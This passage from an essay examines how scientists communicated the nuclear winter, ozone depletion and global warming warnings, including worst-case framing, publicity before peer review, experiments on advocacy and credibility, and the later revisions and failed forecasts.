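Sagan then proposed a threshold of very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which a war could cause the climatic catastrophe. He described the threshold as crude, but used it to call for cutting the world's arsenals by more than 90 percent. Martin observed that a sharp threshold is convenient for policy, and that the result would have seemed to depend more on targeting if the scenarios had produced a wider spread of smoke.

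A three-dimensional model at Livermore gave the general idea some support. In the model, about 150 million tonnes of smoke in July cooled the land underneath by as much as 30 to 35 °C, while a tenth as much smoke had very little effect. The effects become serious somewhere between those amounts, but nobody can convert that point into a number of warheads without knowing what they would hit.

Martin also criticised the use of a one-dimensional model, which calculates temperatures in a single vertical column of air. The TTAPS team estimated that oceans would reduce the cooling by about 30 percent in the middle of continents and 70 percent near coasts. They discussed this in the text, but most readers looked at the abstract and the tables, where the extreme land temperatures stood out. The biology team then applied those temperatures to the whole globe. A 1985 National Academies report defended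 one-dimensional models as "extremely useful for sensitivity studies", because they need little computing time. That reasonably justifies using the model to compare one war with another, but it doesn't justify announcing a temperature of −23 °C.

Sagan was open about a further simplification. He expected winds to moderate the cooling by some 30 percent, but ignored this in the rest of the article "to provide a small margin of safety". However, he also ignored two effects that could have kept the smoke in the air for longer. A margin of safety, though right for a bridge, moves a forecast away from the best estimate, and readers who miss the explanation will take the padded figure for that estimate.

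Martin's most damaging point concerned extinction. Ehrlich and colleagues wrote in the abstract of *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (1983) that "extinction of the human species itself cannot be excluded", and they presented their conclusions as the consensus of the meeting. Yet Martin found that they raised human extinction only in the summary and conclusion, and never discussed it in the body of the paper. They listed many hazards without explaining how everybody would die. As a counterexample, Martin offered Tasmania, a Southern Hemisphere island with hydroelectric power, a modest population and many sheep. The biologists also overlooked ways to stretch the food supply, such as eating grain instead of meat or growing food on land used for export crops.

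The claim that human extinction "cannot be excluded" was the worst lapse by Sagan's own rule. He reckoned that extinction would prevent the births of some 500 trillion people over the next ten million years, which made the stakes a million times greater than in a war that killed hundreds of millions. The claim therefore needed the best evidence in either paper, but it had the least. Its wording is also too vague to test, since it fits a chance of one in three as well as one in a million. By the end of Sagan's article, it had become "a real danger of the extinction of humanity".

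### The burden of proof

There is a serious argument for studying worst cases. Ehrlich and his colleagues held that decision-makers should know what the most damaging scenarios would do. Governments routinely prepare for attacks they think unlikely, yet by 1983 their leaders had planned for nuclear war without considering its effect on the climate. Sagan added that earlier studies of nuclear weapons had nearly always erred by missing harmful effects. In his *Parade* article he cited the 1954 Bravo test, which had about twice the expected yield and dropped fallout on islanders more than 200 kilometres away. In the same article, he doubted that scientists' usual caution was appropriate when billions of lives were at stake.

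This defence works only for scenarios labelled as worst cases, but the TTAPS team wrote in their abstract that "the most probable first-order effects are serious". An author can defend a number as the most probable or as the worst possible, but cannot switch between the two when challenged.

The US government once required its agencies to analyse the worst possible consequences of a project whenever important information was missing, but later dropped the rule. Masterman (1989), writing in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, opposed bringing it back, arguing that it would probably keep agencies from using other methods of judging risk and make environmental concerns count for less in their decisions.

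Critics of the nuclear winter theory wanted the research to focus on the most likely outcome, and they expected the theory's proponents to show that catastrophe was close to certain. Martin concluded that the two sides disagreed about what the research had to prove.

Let p be the probability that the harm will come if nobody acts, B the loss that a justified warning averts, and R the cost of a false alarm, including lost trust. On average a warning gains pB and costs (1 − p)R. It is worth giving when the gain is larger:

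pB > (1 − p)R, which means p > R / (B + R)

If B is 50 and R is 1, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent. If R is also 50, the threshold rises to 50 percent, so the harm must be more likely than not before a warning is justified. Two people who both put the chance of nuclear winter at 10 percent could therefore disagree about whether to warn, without either misreading the science.

The critics had some reason to set R high. In 1985 the US Defense Department told Congress that the country must not relax its deterrence in the hope that fear of nuclear winter would restrain the Soviet Union. If a false alarm weakened deterrence and so made war more likely, the harm would go far beyond embarrassment.

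The formula also assumes that people heed the warning. If they heed it only one time in five, the expected benefit falls from 50 to 10 and the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9 percent. The assumption may not hold for nuclear winter, because Scouras and colleagues found it unclear whether nuclear winter had changed any nuclear policy.

The formula is barely useful for extinction. If B is a million times R, a one-in-a-million chance is enough to justify a warning, and someone could claim that chance for almost any frightening story. The case for a warning then depends entirely on the evidence for p, and Sagan's higher standard applies to that evidence. His complaint about scientific caution concerns a separate question, how large a risk must be before a scientist should speak. He could consistently demand strong evidence for the probability he stated and insist on stating it even when it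 was small.

When a risk passes the threshold, a scientist is justified in saying "there is a 2 percent chance of this", but not "this will happen". The stakes affect whether to speak, but they don't change how likely the harm is. A scientist who turns 2 percent risks into flat predictions will be wrong 49 times in 50, and will lose more trust than by stating the odds honestly. If exaggerating in this way raises R from 1 to 10, the threshold becomes 10/60, or about 17 percent, and a 2 percent risk no longer justifies a warning.

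### Which case to put first

A baseline case gives the public one figure to remember and other scientists one to check. This approach has failed when outside specialists found a main input to be at the edge of the plausible range, as Levi and Rothman did with the area of city burning. The best precaution is to choose the baseline before seeing the results, or to take one from an earlier study by people with no interest in the outcome.

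Officials who must prepare for disaster have good reason to ask for the worst case, but it becomes a problem when people repeat it without its conditions. Myers, a co-author of the biology paper, did this when he wrote that the threshold might be as low as 100 megatons and pointed out that Britain's arsenal alone was much larger. According to Martin, a militarily realistic attack of 100 megatons would burn relatively few cities and probably cause little cooling. If a co-author could overlook the conditions, newspaper readers were unlikely to remember them.

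A range is the most candid estimate when the inputs are as uncertain as the smoke was, but a wide range fails if each camp quotes only the end it likes. The international Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) tried to prevent this in its 1986 assessment by avoiding both minimum and worst-case analyses. It chose a "middle ground" that would, with reasonable probability, include the real consequences of a major war.

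A range can also look wider than it is if its cases differ in ways that hardly affect the result. The TTAPS wars ran from 100 to 10,000 megatons, but Martin pointed out that the amount of soot stayed fairly constant across them. Readers who saw severe cold in war after war could easily believe that a war's size made little difference, but the team had given the small war nearly ten times as much smoke as its own baseline figures implied.

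## Going public and asking for a policy

Sagan told the public about nuclear winter on 30 October 1983, 54 days before other scientists could read in *Science* how the TTAPS team had reached its figures. Many have since concluded that going public first did lasting damage to the theory. The ozone and climate warnings offer a rough test of that view, because Rowland and Molina published before they campaigned, and Hansen asked for no policy when he testified in 1988.

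| | Nuclear winter, 1983 | Ozone, 1974 | Climate, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in print | A 1982 paper on smoke, but not the TTAPS study | The full theory | The temperature record, but not Hansen's new forecasts |
| Speaker | Sagan, a television celebrity | Two chemists unknown to the public | The head of a NASA institute |
| Medium | Sunday magazine and a conference, with a hired publicity firm | Press conference at a chemists' meeting | Testimony to a Senate committee |
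| Policy request | Fewer than 1,000 nuclear weapons | A ban on releasing CFCs | None |
| Colleagues' complaint | Too much certainty, and publicity before publication | Too much zeal | Too much confidence |

### A Sunday magazine and a publicity firm

The publicity effort began six months before the *Parade* article. According to *Reason*, the organisers of the Washington conference hired the public relations firm Porter & Novelli in April 1983, the same month the outside reviewers met in Cambridge. The $100,000 campaign targeted *Parade* and Phil Donahue's television talk show, among others. The firm's chairman, Jack Porter, later told a science writers' newsletter that the American invasion of Grenada, a few days before the conference, had helped. The military restricted coverage of the invasion, so reporters came home and needed something else to write about.

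Conferences often hire publicists, but these organisers committed themselves to a campaign months before the team had finished revising its work in response to the reviewers. They could still have cancelled the campaign, though people who have paid for an announcement have a reason to make it.

Estimates of *Parade*'s reach differ by a factor of five. *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation*, published by NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, gives a figure of 10 million Americans, close to Smithsonian magazine's. A hostile commentary from the Independent Institute, a libertarian research organisation, says the magazine claimed a readership of 50 million. The larger figure may include everyone in a household that took a newspaper with *Parade* inside it. Ten million is the safer number, though it does not show how many people read Sagan's article.

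Sagan said that more than 100 scientists in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union had scrutinised the results, and that "the overall conclusion seems to be agreed upon". He also conceded that the team might have missed something important and that the real effects might be milder. Within a day, on 31 October, ABC left out that concession in a broadcast that Retro Report replays in a documentary. ABC announced that Sagan "and more than 100 other scientists have concluded" that the long-term effects would be much worse than anyone had predicted. The broadcast presented scientists who had checked the work as having vouched for it. Sagan was partly responsible, since he had claimed that they agreed.

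*Parade* also gave a slightly different temperature on land, −25 °C instead of the −23 °C in *Science*. The difference is trivial, but until the *Science* paper came out in December, only people who had seen the manuscript could have noticed it.

The conference opened on Halloween, and Sagan told the scientists and reporters there that he wished his subject were "only a ghost story", Fellman reports in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, counts the *Parade* article as one of two media events that put nuclear war before the public that autumn. Three weeks later, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Americans had been hearing about nuclear apocalypse for two months before specialists could read the TTAPS paper.

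Sagan ended the *Parade* article by saying that people could still safeguard their civilisation if they chose to, but its main text did not say how many weapons should remain. He saved the call for fewer than 1,000 weapons for *Foreign Affairs*, which officials and scholars read. This sensibly separated the finding from the remedy, but he made both arguments within weeks of each other, and his critics treated them as one campaign.

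### A press conference in Atlantic City

Rowland and Molina's June 1974 paper in *Nature* attracted little attention outside their field. Other chemists had almost three months to read the calculation before the two held a press conference in September, at an American Chemical Society meeting in Atlantic City, and called for a ban on releasing CFCs.

James Lovelock, a British chemist and inventor, thought they were going too far. He had built the detector that first found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, and news of his measurements had led Rowland to work on the problem. In 1973 Lovelock had written that the gases posed no conceivable hazard. Now he called for a "bit of British caution" and complained of the pair's "missionary" zeal, according to Brooks (2012) in *Sherwood Rowland*, a New Statesman article.

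Lovelock had a reasonable case, since in 1974 the theory consisted of laboratory chemistry and a calculation, and nobody had yet measured any ozone loss caused by CFCs. But Rowland and Molina had estimated that the gases would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, so waiting a few years for measurements would add gas that no later ban could remove. Rowland gave his own answer in a 1986 New Yorker interview, quoted in RealClimate's *Sherwood Rowland, CFCs, ozone depletion and the public role of scientists* (2012), when he asked what use it was to have a science that could make predictions if scientists would only "stand around and wait for them to come true".

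Brooks writes that colleagues shunned Rowland for his activism, and that almost no university chemistry department invited him to speak for nearly a decade. Industry groups did not invite him for 12 years, but they had an obvious reason, since he wanted to ban the industry's products. The lack of university invitations is better evidence that other chemists disliked the campaign.

### Hansen's 99 percent

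On 23 June 1988, in a summer of drought and heat, Hansen, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that the Earth was warmer than at any time since instrumental measurements began. He attributed the warming to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence" and said it was already making summer heat waves more likely. He did not recommend a policy. Afterwards he told reporters that it was time to "stop waffling".

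Most people remember Hansen's testimony for its 99 percent figure. He compared recent temperatures with a 30-year average and estimated that chance alone had about a 1 percent probability of producing so much warming. He concluded with 99 percent confidence that the warming was a real trend, which is a weaker claim than 99 percent confidence that greenhouse gases had caused it. The next day the *New York Times* merged the two claims, reporting that Hansen had called it 99 percent certain that the warming came from carbon dioxide and other artificial gases.

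Other climate scientists had good reasons to object. The 1 percent figure depended on how much the climate varies naturally, and 30 years is a short period for judging that. A slow natural swing could also produce a real trend. In June 1989 Richard Kerr reported on the dispute for *Science* under the headline "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". He found that many of Hansen's colleagues thought greenhouse warming had probably begun, but disliked hearing a scientist say so to Congress without the usual qualifications.

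The warming continued, so Hansen was right about the trend. But his colleagues objected that he had claimed more than the evidence supported in June 1988, and later temperatures cannot settle that. Some of them may also have objected to protect a professional habit of hedging, which is a worse reason.

### What publishing first would have prevented

In Reason in 1985, Howard Maccabee called it very unusual to pay for and launch a publicity campaign before publishing the study, and said the practice had more in common with attempts to manipulate the stock market than with honest inquiry. The principle behind his complaint is sound, because if a claim reaches 10 million people before specialists see the calculation, those specialists can't give an informed reply while the public is making up its mind.

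Sagan had a partial defence. According to *Smithsonian* magazine, *Science had* accepted the paper and scientists had reviewed it in Cambridge before he went public. But this was little help to climate modellers who had not been invited to the review.

Most of the other objections would have been raised even if Sagan had published in *Science* before *Parade*. Maddox wrote in *Nature* that talk about some of the consequences of nuclear war should wait until scientists better understood the assumptions, and one paper in *Science* would hardly have been enough for him. In December 1984 a National Research Council panel published its own study, which Sagan quickly took as an endorsement. Jonathan Katz, a physicist on the panel, corrected him in a letter to the *New York Times*. He pointed out that the panel had stressed very large uncertainties, and wrote that the problem did not need "partisans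 claiming that it is settled". The TTAPS paper had been out for a year by then, and Katz's objection to Sagan's certainty did not depend on the *Parade* article.

The request for a policy started a separate dispute. In March 1985 Sagan told two House subcommittees that he would give a Pentagon report on nuclear winter a D, or perhaps a C minus, if a graduate student had handed it in. The Pentagon had accepted that nuclear war could bring a climatic disaster but saw no need to rethink its strategy. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, replied that he had not heard "a word of science" from Sagan, only a "shallow, demagogic" statement about policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*. Perle had a strategy to defend, but Martin, who did not, also noticed that proponents of the strong version of the theory were distancing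 themselves from politics while a few of them spelled out what governments should do.

The historian Jill Lepore explains the damage differently. In a 2017 New Yorker essay, she described "the political campaign waged against nuclear winter". The New Yorker and Me, a blog about the magazine, reproduces the passage in *January 30, 2017, Issue* (2017). People who opposed Sagan because he threatened the nuclear build-up would have opposed him whichever publication had come first, though a different order might have made it a little harder for them.

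The cases of Rowland and Hansen also count against the common verdict. Rowland published before he went public and so escaped the charge of announcing results that nobody could check, yet Lovelock still called him a missionary and chemistry departments still avoided him. Hansen's newest forecasts appeared in the *Journal of Geophysical Research* on 20 August 1988, 58 days after he testified. That gap was slightly longer than Sagan's but never became a famous grievance. One difference is that Hansen's central claim concerned temperatures already in print, while Sagan's concerned the unpublished model itself.

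Releasing a result too early can do harm even when the result doesn't exaggerate the danger. In 1976 Rowland announced an unreviewed calculation that made CFCs look less dangerous, which favoured industry. He found the mistake two months later, but by then the National Academy of Sciences had delayed its report on CFCs.

Sagan probably did some damage by going public before the scientific paper was published, but less than he did by sounding so certain. The early release gave critics a complaint that any reader could understand without knowing physics, and he could have avoided it by waiting eight weeks. However, three cases are too few to separate the effects of timing, tone and asking for a policy, especially as nuclear winter also had the weakest evidence of the three.

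### Experiments on advocacy and trust

Many scientists think it is a mistake to ask for a policy. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* summarises their view that scientists have influence because people see them as impartial, and so would lose more in the long run by damaging that reputation than they could gain through activism. Since the mid-2010s researchers have tested part of this claim.

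John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University published the best-known experiment in 2017. In the summer of 2014, they showed American adults a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, as a team member explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. The post had six versions, which Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes as a scale from a bare finding about carbon dioxide levels to requests for specific measures.

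The 1,235 participants trusted Wilson no less when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or asked for limits on emissions from coal power plants. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that his credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and then only slightly. IFLScience's *Scientists Shouldn't Be Too Scared Of The Public When Discussing Climate Change* quotes a possible reason from Kotcher's team. Some people wrongly believe that nuclear power is a major cause of climate change, so Wilson may have seemed to them not to know his subject. If so, he lost trust mainly because he seemed incompetent rather than because he advocated a policy.

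Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to take them as a "green light" to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017). The team tested Facebook posts, a mild form of advocacy, but not rallies, newspaper articles or civil disobedience.

In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) also used Dr Wilson, but as the author of opinion articles in *USA Today*. They randomly assigned 2,453 American adults to read one of 12 articles. Each article was about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change, and either gave only information, added a mild request or added a controversial one. On flu, the mild request was for a law requiring signs about hand washing, and the controversial one was for a law requiring every American to get a flu shot each year. The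 table shows how much each kind of request changed his credibility, on an eight-point scale, compared with giving information alone. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Topic | Mild request | Controversial request |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 |

The scientist lost trust only when he backed compulsory flu shots. The loss was about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's ratings differ. Controversy alone does not explain it, because participants rated the flu-shot law only slightly more controversial than the stronger climate law, at 3.64 against 3.51 out of 5. This may be because a compulsory injection affects the reader's own body, but Beall and colleagues did not test that.

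Newer experiments have tested stronger forms of advocacy and audiences in other countries. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, showed 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore drilling, which was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In some versions an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, endorsed or joined the protest, and in others no scientist appeared. The participants' answers were 38 times as likely if Fraser's involvement had no effect on trust in environmental scientists as if it had one.

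The evidence about Fraser's own credibility is much weaker. Participants could rate him only if he appeared in their article, so the team could compare joining a protest with endorsing one, but not with doing neither. The ratio in favour of no difference between the two was only 1.85. Fewer than a third of those who read about him mentioned a scientist's involvement when they summarised the article, so many may have overlooked him. His presence did not reduce support for drilling either.

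In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (2026), van Sebille, Weel and colleagues asked 996 adults in the Netherlands to read a professor's article on replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers found him slightly more credible when he urged them to do it than when he gave a neutral account, though all the average scores were between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7. In the advocating version he also said he had dug up his own tiles, and this personal detail may explain the gain. People who worried little about climate change trusted the advocate slightly less than the neutral author, while people who worried a lot trusted him slightly more.

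Other researchers have found drawbacks to advocacy. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites a 2020 experiment by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland, in which messages about the need to change personal behaviour or public policy lowered trust in climate scientists. Dablander and colleagues note that surveys before and after the March for Science, a set of mass demonstrations in 2017, found that attitudes to scientists had polarised but attitudes to their research had not. Endorsing a candidate seems riskier than endorsing a policy. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* describes an experiment in which reminding people that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president lowered trust in the journal among his opponent's supporters. Trust among Biden's supporters rose little or not at all, so the endorsement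 probably reduced trust overall.

Finnerty and colleagues reviewed the whole literature in 2026 and found no consistent evidence that climate advocacy strengthens or undermines scientists' credibility, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*. That is a fair reading of mixed results, but it is still useful to know which requests lost trust. Scientists lost trust when they asked for nuclear power plants or compulsory flu shots, but not when they asked for limits on coal emissions, signs about hand washing or greener gardens. A journal lost trust by backing a candidate.

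A ban on spray-can gases, which many people gave up voluntarily, looks more like the requests that did not reduce trust in the scientists, while Sagan's proposal to scrap more than nine-tenths of the world's nuclear weapons during an arms race looks more like those that did. This is only a guess, because nobody ran such an experiment in 1974 or 1983. The fictional scientists also had an easier time than the real ones, because they were strangers who delivered a single message and no industry or Pentagon official answered them.

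The experiments also measured trust among the general public, but Rowland's losses were among chemists. Climate scientists still worry about both groups. *Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 of them, distinguishes the fear that the public will stop believing science from the fear that colleagues will doubt an advocate's ability to do objective work. A young researcher cannot learn from a survey of newspaper readers whether the second fear is justified. Rowland was already an established professor when he called for the ban, and could go on working without the invitations.

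## Correcting estimates and handling failed predictions

Rowland, Sagan and Hansen all took calculations to the public while other scientists were still improving them, so some of their numbers were bound to change. Revising a number is awkward when opponents are looking for weaknesses. Forecasting something by a specific date is even riskier, because anyone can see if it hasn't happened by then.

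### Ozone estimates that rose and fell

In 1976 defenders of CFCs suggested that nitrogen compounds in the stratosphere might mop up the chlorine before it did much harm. The reaction joins chlorine monoxide to nitrogen dioxide:

ClO + NO₂ → ClONO₂

The product, chlorine nitrate, does not destroy ozone. Rowland took the idea seriously and announced that his estimates of ozone loss had been 20 to 30 percent too pessimistic, according to Brooks. That change would reduce a forecast loss of 10 percent to 7 or 8 percent, but the *Observer* reported that the "Aerosol scare 'may be over'". Rowland had not checked the work thoroughly, and two months later he found the mistake.

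Brooks blames the confusion for weakening the report that the National Academy of Sciences finally issued that year. The *New York Times* reported that the Academy wanted to curb aerosols, while the *Washington Post* ran the headline "Aerosol Ban Opposed by Science Unit". Both were partly right, because the Academy favoured restrictions but advised the government to wait up to two years for better data. The lasting damage was probably small, since the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Rowland acted too hastily, but his readiness to lower his own estimate in public is hard to reconcile with Lovelock's picture of him as a missionary.

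The Academy later revised its estimates several times. The table shows the projections in its reports of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC releases continued at roughly their then-current rate.

| Academy report | Expected eventual loss | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% | First full estimate, with chlorine nitrate included |
| 1979 | About 16.5% | A reaction that indirectly frees chlorine proved much faster than chemists had thought |
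| 1982 | 5–9% | New measurements of other reactions implied less free chlorine |
| 1984 | 2–4% | Further laboratory revisions |

The possible 1 percent increase that *Reason* cited from the 1984 report came from a calculation that also allowed for rising levels of other gases.

A newspaper reader would have seen the danger more than double and then shrink by about four-fifths. It was reasonable to conclude that the chemists were unsure of their answer. It was a mistake to conclude that the danger was going away, though anyone who drew a line through the last three figures would have thought so. All four estimates dealt with gases reacting with other gases. Over Antarctica the important reactions take place on cloud particles, where chlorine nitrate, the compound that had seemed to make CFCs safer, gives its chlorine back:

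ClONO₂ + HCl → Cl₂ + HNO₃

Sunlight splits the Cl₂ in spring and ozone destruction begins. By the time the Academy published its lowest estimate, October ozone over the British station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third. The revisions were honest and reflected new measurements, but they could only correct the reactions already in the models.

### Nuclear autumn

The best-known correction to the nuclear winter predictions came from Thompson and Schneider (1986), two climate modellers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. They published their results as *Nuclear winter reappraised* in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had called for deep cuts in nuclear weapons two and a half years earlier.

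Thompson and Schneider replaced the TTAPS team's single column of air with a three-dimensional model that included winds, seasons and oceans. In their model, winds carried warmth inland from the sea, smoke spread in patches, and rain removed more of the smoke. For a war in July, they found an average cooling of about 10 °C over land in the northern middle latitudes, whereas TTAPS had found a fall of more than 30 °C. A winter war had much less effect. Thompson and Schneider wrote that the theory's global apocalyptic conclusions "can now be relegated to a vanishingly low level of probability".

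Many critics took this as a retraction. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on a sceptical blog, still treats the shrinking figures as a scandal. It quotes George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" he could remember. It also quotes the climatologist Kerry Emanuel, who wrote in *Nature* that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". Emanuel's comment appeared early in 1986, some months before the *Foreign Affairs* article, so the correction came too late to have caused or prevented that loss of trust.

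The post also compares the single-digit cooling in recent studies by Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, with the −25 °C of the original warning. The comparison is unfair because the recent figure is a drop in the average temperature of the whole planet, including the oceans, while the original figure is the temperature that land would reach.

Thompson and Schneider denied that they had retracted the theory, and they had a good case. They had given up the claims that nuclear winter might exterminate humanity and that there was a sharp threshold beyond which a war would cause it, but they still held that smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests and starve people far from the fighting. Cooling of 10 °C in July would destroy crops across much of the Northern Hemisphere. But the result became known as "nuclear autumn", which sounds mild, and the name probably did more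 than the article to persuade people that the danger had passed.

Scientists received the milder version fairly well. In 1989 Fellman reported that the theory was making a comeback after fading from public view, in a form that was "far from being a Halloween horror story". The next year the TTAPS team published its own reappraisal in *Science*, which estimated less cooling than it had in 1983.

### The dispute over soot

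Estimates had grown milder by 1986, but when university scientists returned to the subject in 2007, their newer models showed sunlight heating the soot and lifting it higher, so that the cooling lasted for years. Since 2017, scientists at the American weapons laboratories have challenged these newer results too.

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs. They first placed 5 million tonnes of soot about 9 to 13 kilometres up in the model, and got much the same effect on climate as earlier studies. They then simulated the fires themselves, which produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot. The vast majority stayed in the weather layer, below about 12 kilometres, and soon left the air, so the team found no nuclear winter.

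The Los Alamos team first reproduced the other side's result. This was useful because it showed that the two sides disagreed about fires and hardly at all about climate models.

Robock and his colleagues objected that the simulated fires had too little fuel and too much wind, that the simulation was too short, and that it left out the heat water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. Reisner and colleagues ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel for their 2019 *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*. They defended the short run by arguing that most soot capable of reaching the upper atmosphere rises early, and they agreed that condensation needed more research.

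The weapons scientists also conceded that their simulated fire had not become a firestorm, although the summary of their 2018 paper had referred to "thorough simulations of the firestorm". They argued that a firestorm was unlikely in city centres built mainly of concrete. In 2018 they had called significant global cooling from such a war "highly unlikely", but in the reply they wrote that researchers must fill critical gaps before making "any meaningful assessment of the probability" of a global nuclear winter. They too had overstated their certainty, and they withdrew some of it where few people outside the field would notice.

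A rough calculation shows why condensation matters. Dry air cools by about 10 °C for each kilometre it rises, while the surrounding air is typically only 6 °C colder per kilometre, so a dry plume loses about 4 °C of its excess warmth per kilometre. To climb from 1 kilometre to the tropical stratosphere at about 15 kilometres, it must start about 56 °C warmer than its surroundings, even if it mixes with no cooler air. Simulated dry firestorm plumes have at most half that excess warmth. With moisture included, they can reach the stratosphere, so the later work supports Robock on this point.

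The amount of fuel matters just as much. Wagman and colleagues simulated the same war with moist plumes in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). When the fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, the soot soon left the air and the global climate did not change. At 16 grams, with 100 simultaneous fires like the large urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

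Ross attributes the split to institutional interests, since university scientists tend to find severe effects and the weapons laboratories stand to gain from an aggressive nuclear posture. The pattern is real, but Wagman's team worked at Livermore, a weapons laboratory, and found that either side could be right depending on the fuel. Ross also complains, more practically, that the laboratories do not collaborate with university researchers, who learn of the laboratories' work from conferences and journals. As a result, the two groups correct each other in public, after each has committed to an answer.

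The National Academies committee that reported in 2025 did not choose between them. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well, and that the larger gaps are mainly in knowledge of the fires and of how people would behave. The uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. The committee's four war scenarios, meant as baselines for future modelling, assume that a country would use only half its arsenal.

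Some of the committee's criticisms applied to the university studies. Many of these studies assumed a simple height for the smoke when they should have tested a range, and predictions for the oceans relied on a single model. The committee mainly recommended comparison projects, in which different groups run the same inputs through their own models. Climate scientists have done this for decades. It makes corrections less dramatic, because everyone expects the models to differ and can see where they do.

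Both sides can find support in the committee's findings. In *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) wrote that the question was "no longer whether nuclear war could produce severe environmental effects". That is fair if readers notice the "could". Their estimates ranged from a 12 percent fall in the output of four major crops, for 5 million tonnes of smoke, to 6 billion deaths from famine, for 150 million tonnes. The famine estimate assumes, among other things, that all international food trade stops. They state that assumption and call the behaviour of fuel and fire a key unknown, so they are more careful than Sagan was when he claimed agreement in *Parade*. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

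### The Arctic ozone hole of 1992

NASA faced a harder problem in 1992, when it warned of ozone loss that might happen within weeks. In January its research aircraft found greatly elevated chlorine monoxide in the Arctic stratosphere, a sign that the chlorine there was in a form that would destroy ozone once sunlight returned in spring. On 3 February NASA announced that a major ozone hole, like the one over Antarctica, could develop in the Arctic that season. Eight days later President George H. W. Bush moved up the deadline for ending American CFC production to the end of 1995.

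Then the late winter was warmer than expected. The cloud particles on which the key reactions take place did not form, and nitrogen dioxide could again bind chlorine as chlorine nitrate. No hole formed, although some ozone disappeared, less than the scientists had feared.

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes the criticism that followed. The *Washington Times* called the February warning "the cry of the apocalyptic", accused some people at NASA of creating panic for ideological reasons, and hoped that fewer people would listen next time. In the *Wall Street Journal*, Bob Davis called the episode "another blow to the credibility of the space agency" and thought it might help White House officials who wanted to delay action on ozone. Even a scientist at NOAA, Melvyn Shapiro, implied that this was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman promised no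 further press release "until we have a complete story to tell".

In the winter of 2010–11 the Arctic stratosphere stayed extremely cold for unusually long. Ozone fell to the lowest levels on record there, and NASA compared the resulting hole to those over Antarctica in some years. The mechanism behind the 1992 warning was therefore sound, but the forecast for the spring of 1992 still failed, and anyone defending NASA should admit that.

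The *Washington Times* reasonably complained that the announcement was not "the stuff of peer-reviewed science". But peer review often takes months, and a warning about the coming spring is useless once spring has passed. NASA's promise to wait for a complete story would also make warnings too late, since nobody could know the full story of an Arctic winter until it was over. The agency would avoid embarrassment, but only by giving up short-term warnings.

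A better remedy was to state prominently that the forecast depended on the weather and to attach a probability. Invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose a listener is unsure whether NASA is a careful forecaster or an alarmist whose warnings come true only 5 percent of the time. If NASA gives a 40 percent chance of a hole and none appears, the listener should divide the odds that NASA is careful by about 1.6, because a careful forecaster would miss 60 percent of the time and an alarmist 95 percent. If NASA had said it was 95 percent sure, the listener should divide those odds by 19.

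### Kuwait's smoke and the Arctic's ice

In January 1991, as war over Kuwait approached, Sagan had made a similar forecast with less evidence. He warned that smoke from burning oil wells might rise high enough to disrupt farming in much of South Asia. S. Fred Singer, a physicist, disagreed with him on ABC's *Nightline*. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke rained out after a few days, according to Singer's later account for the Independent Institute, and South Asia did not lose a full year's harvest.

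The Kuwait oil fires were a poor test of nuclear winter, because hundreds of separate fires in a desert do not behave like a burning city. But Sagan chose to apply the same reasoning to them. His forecast for Kuwait was the only one he made about smoke that people could check within months, and critics were entitled to count it against his judgement.

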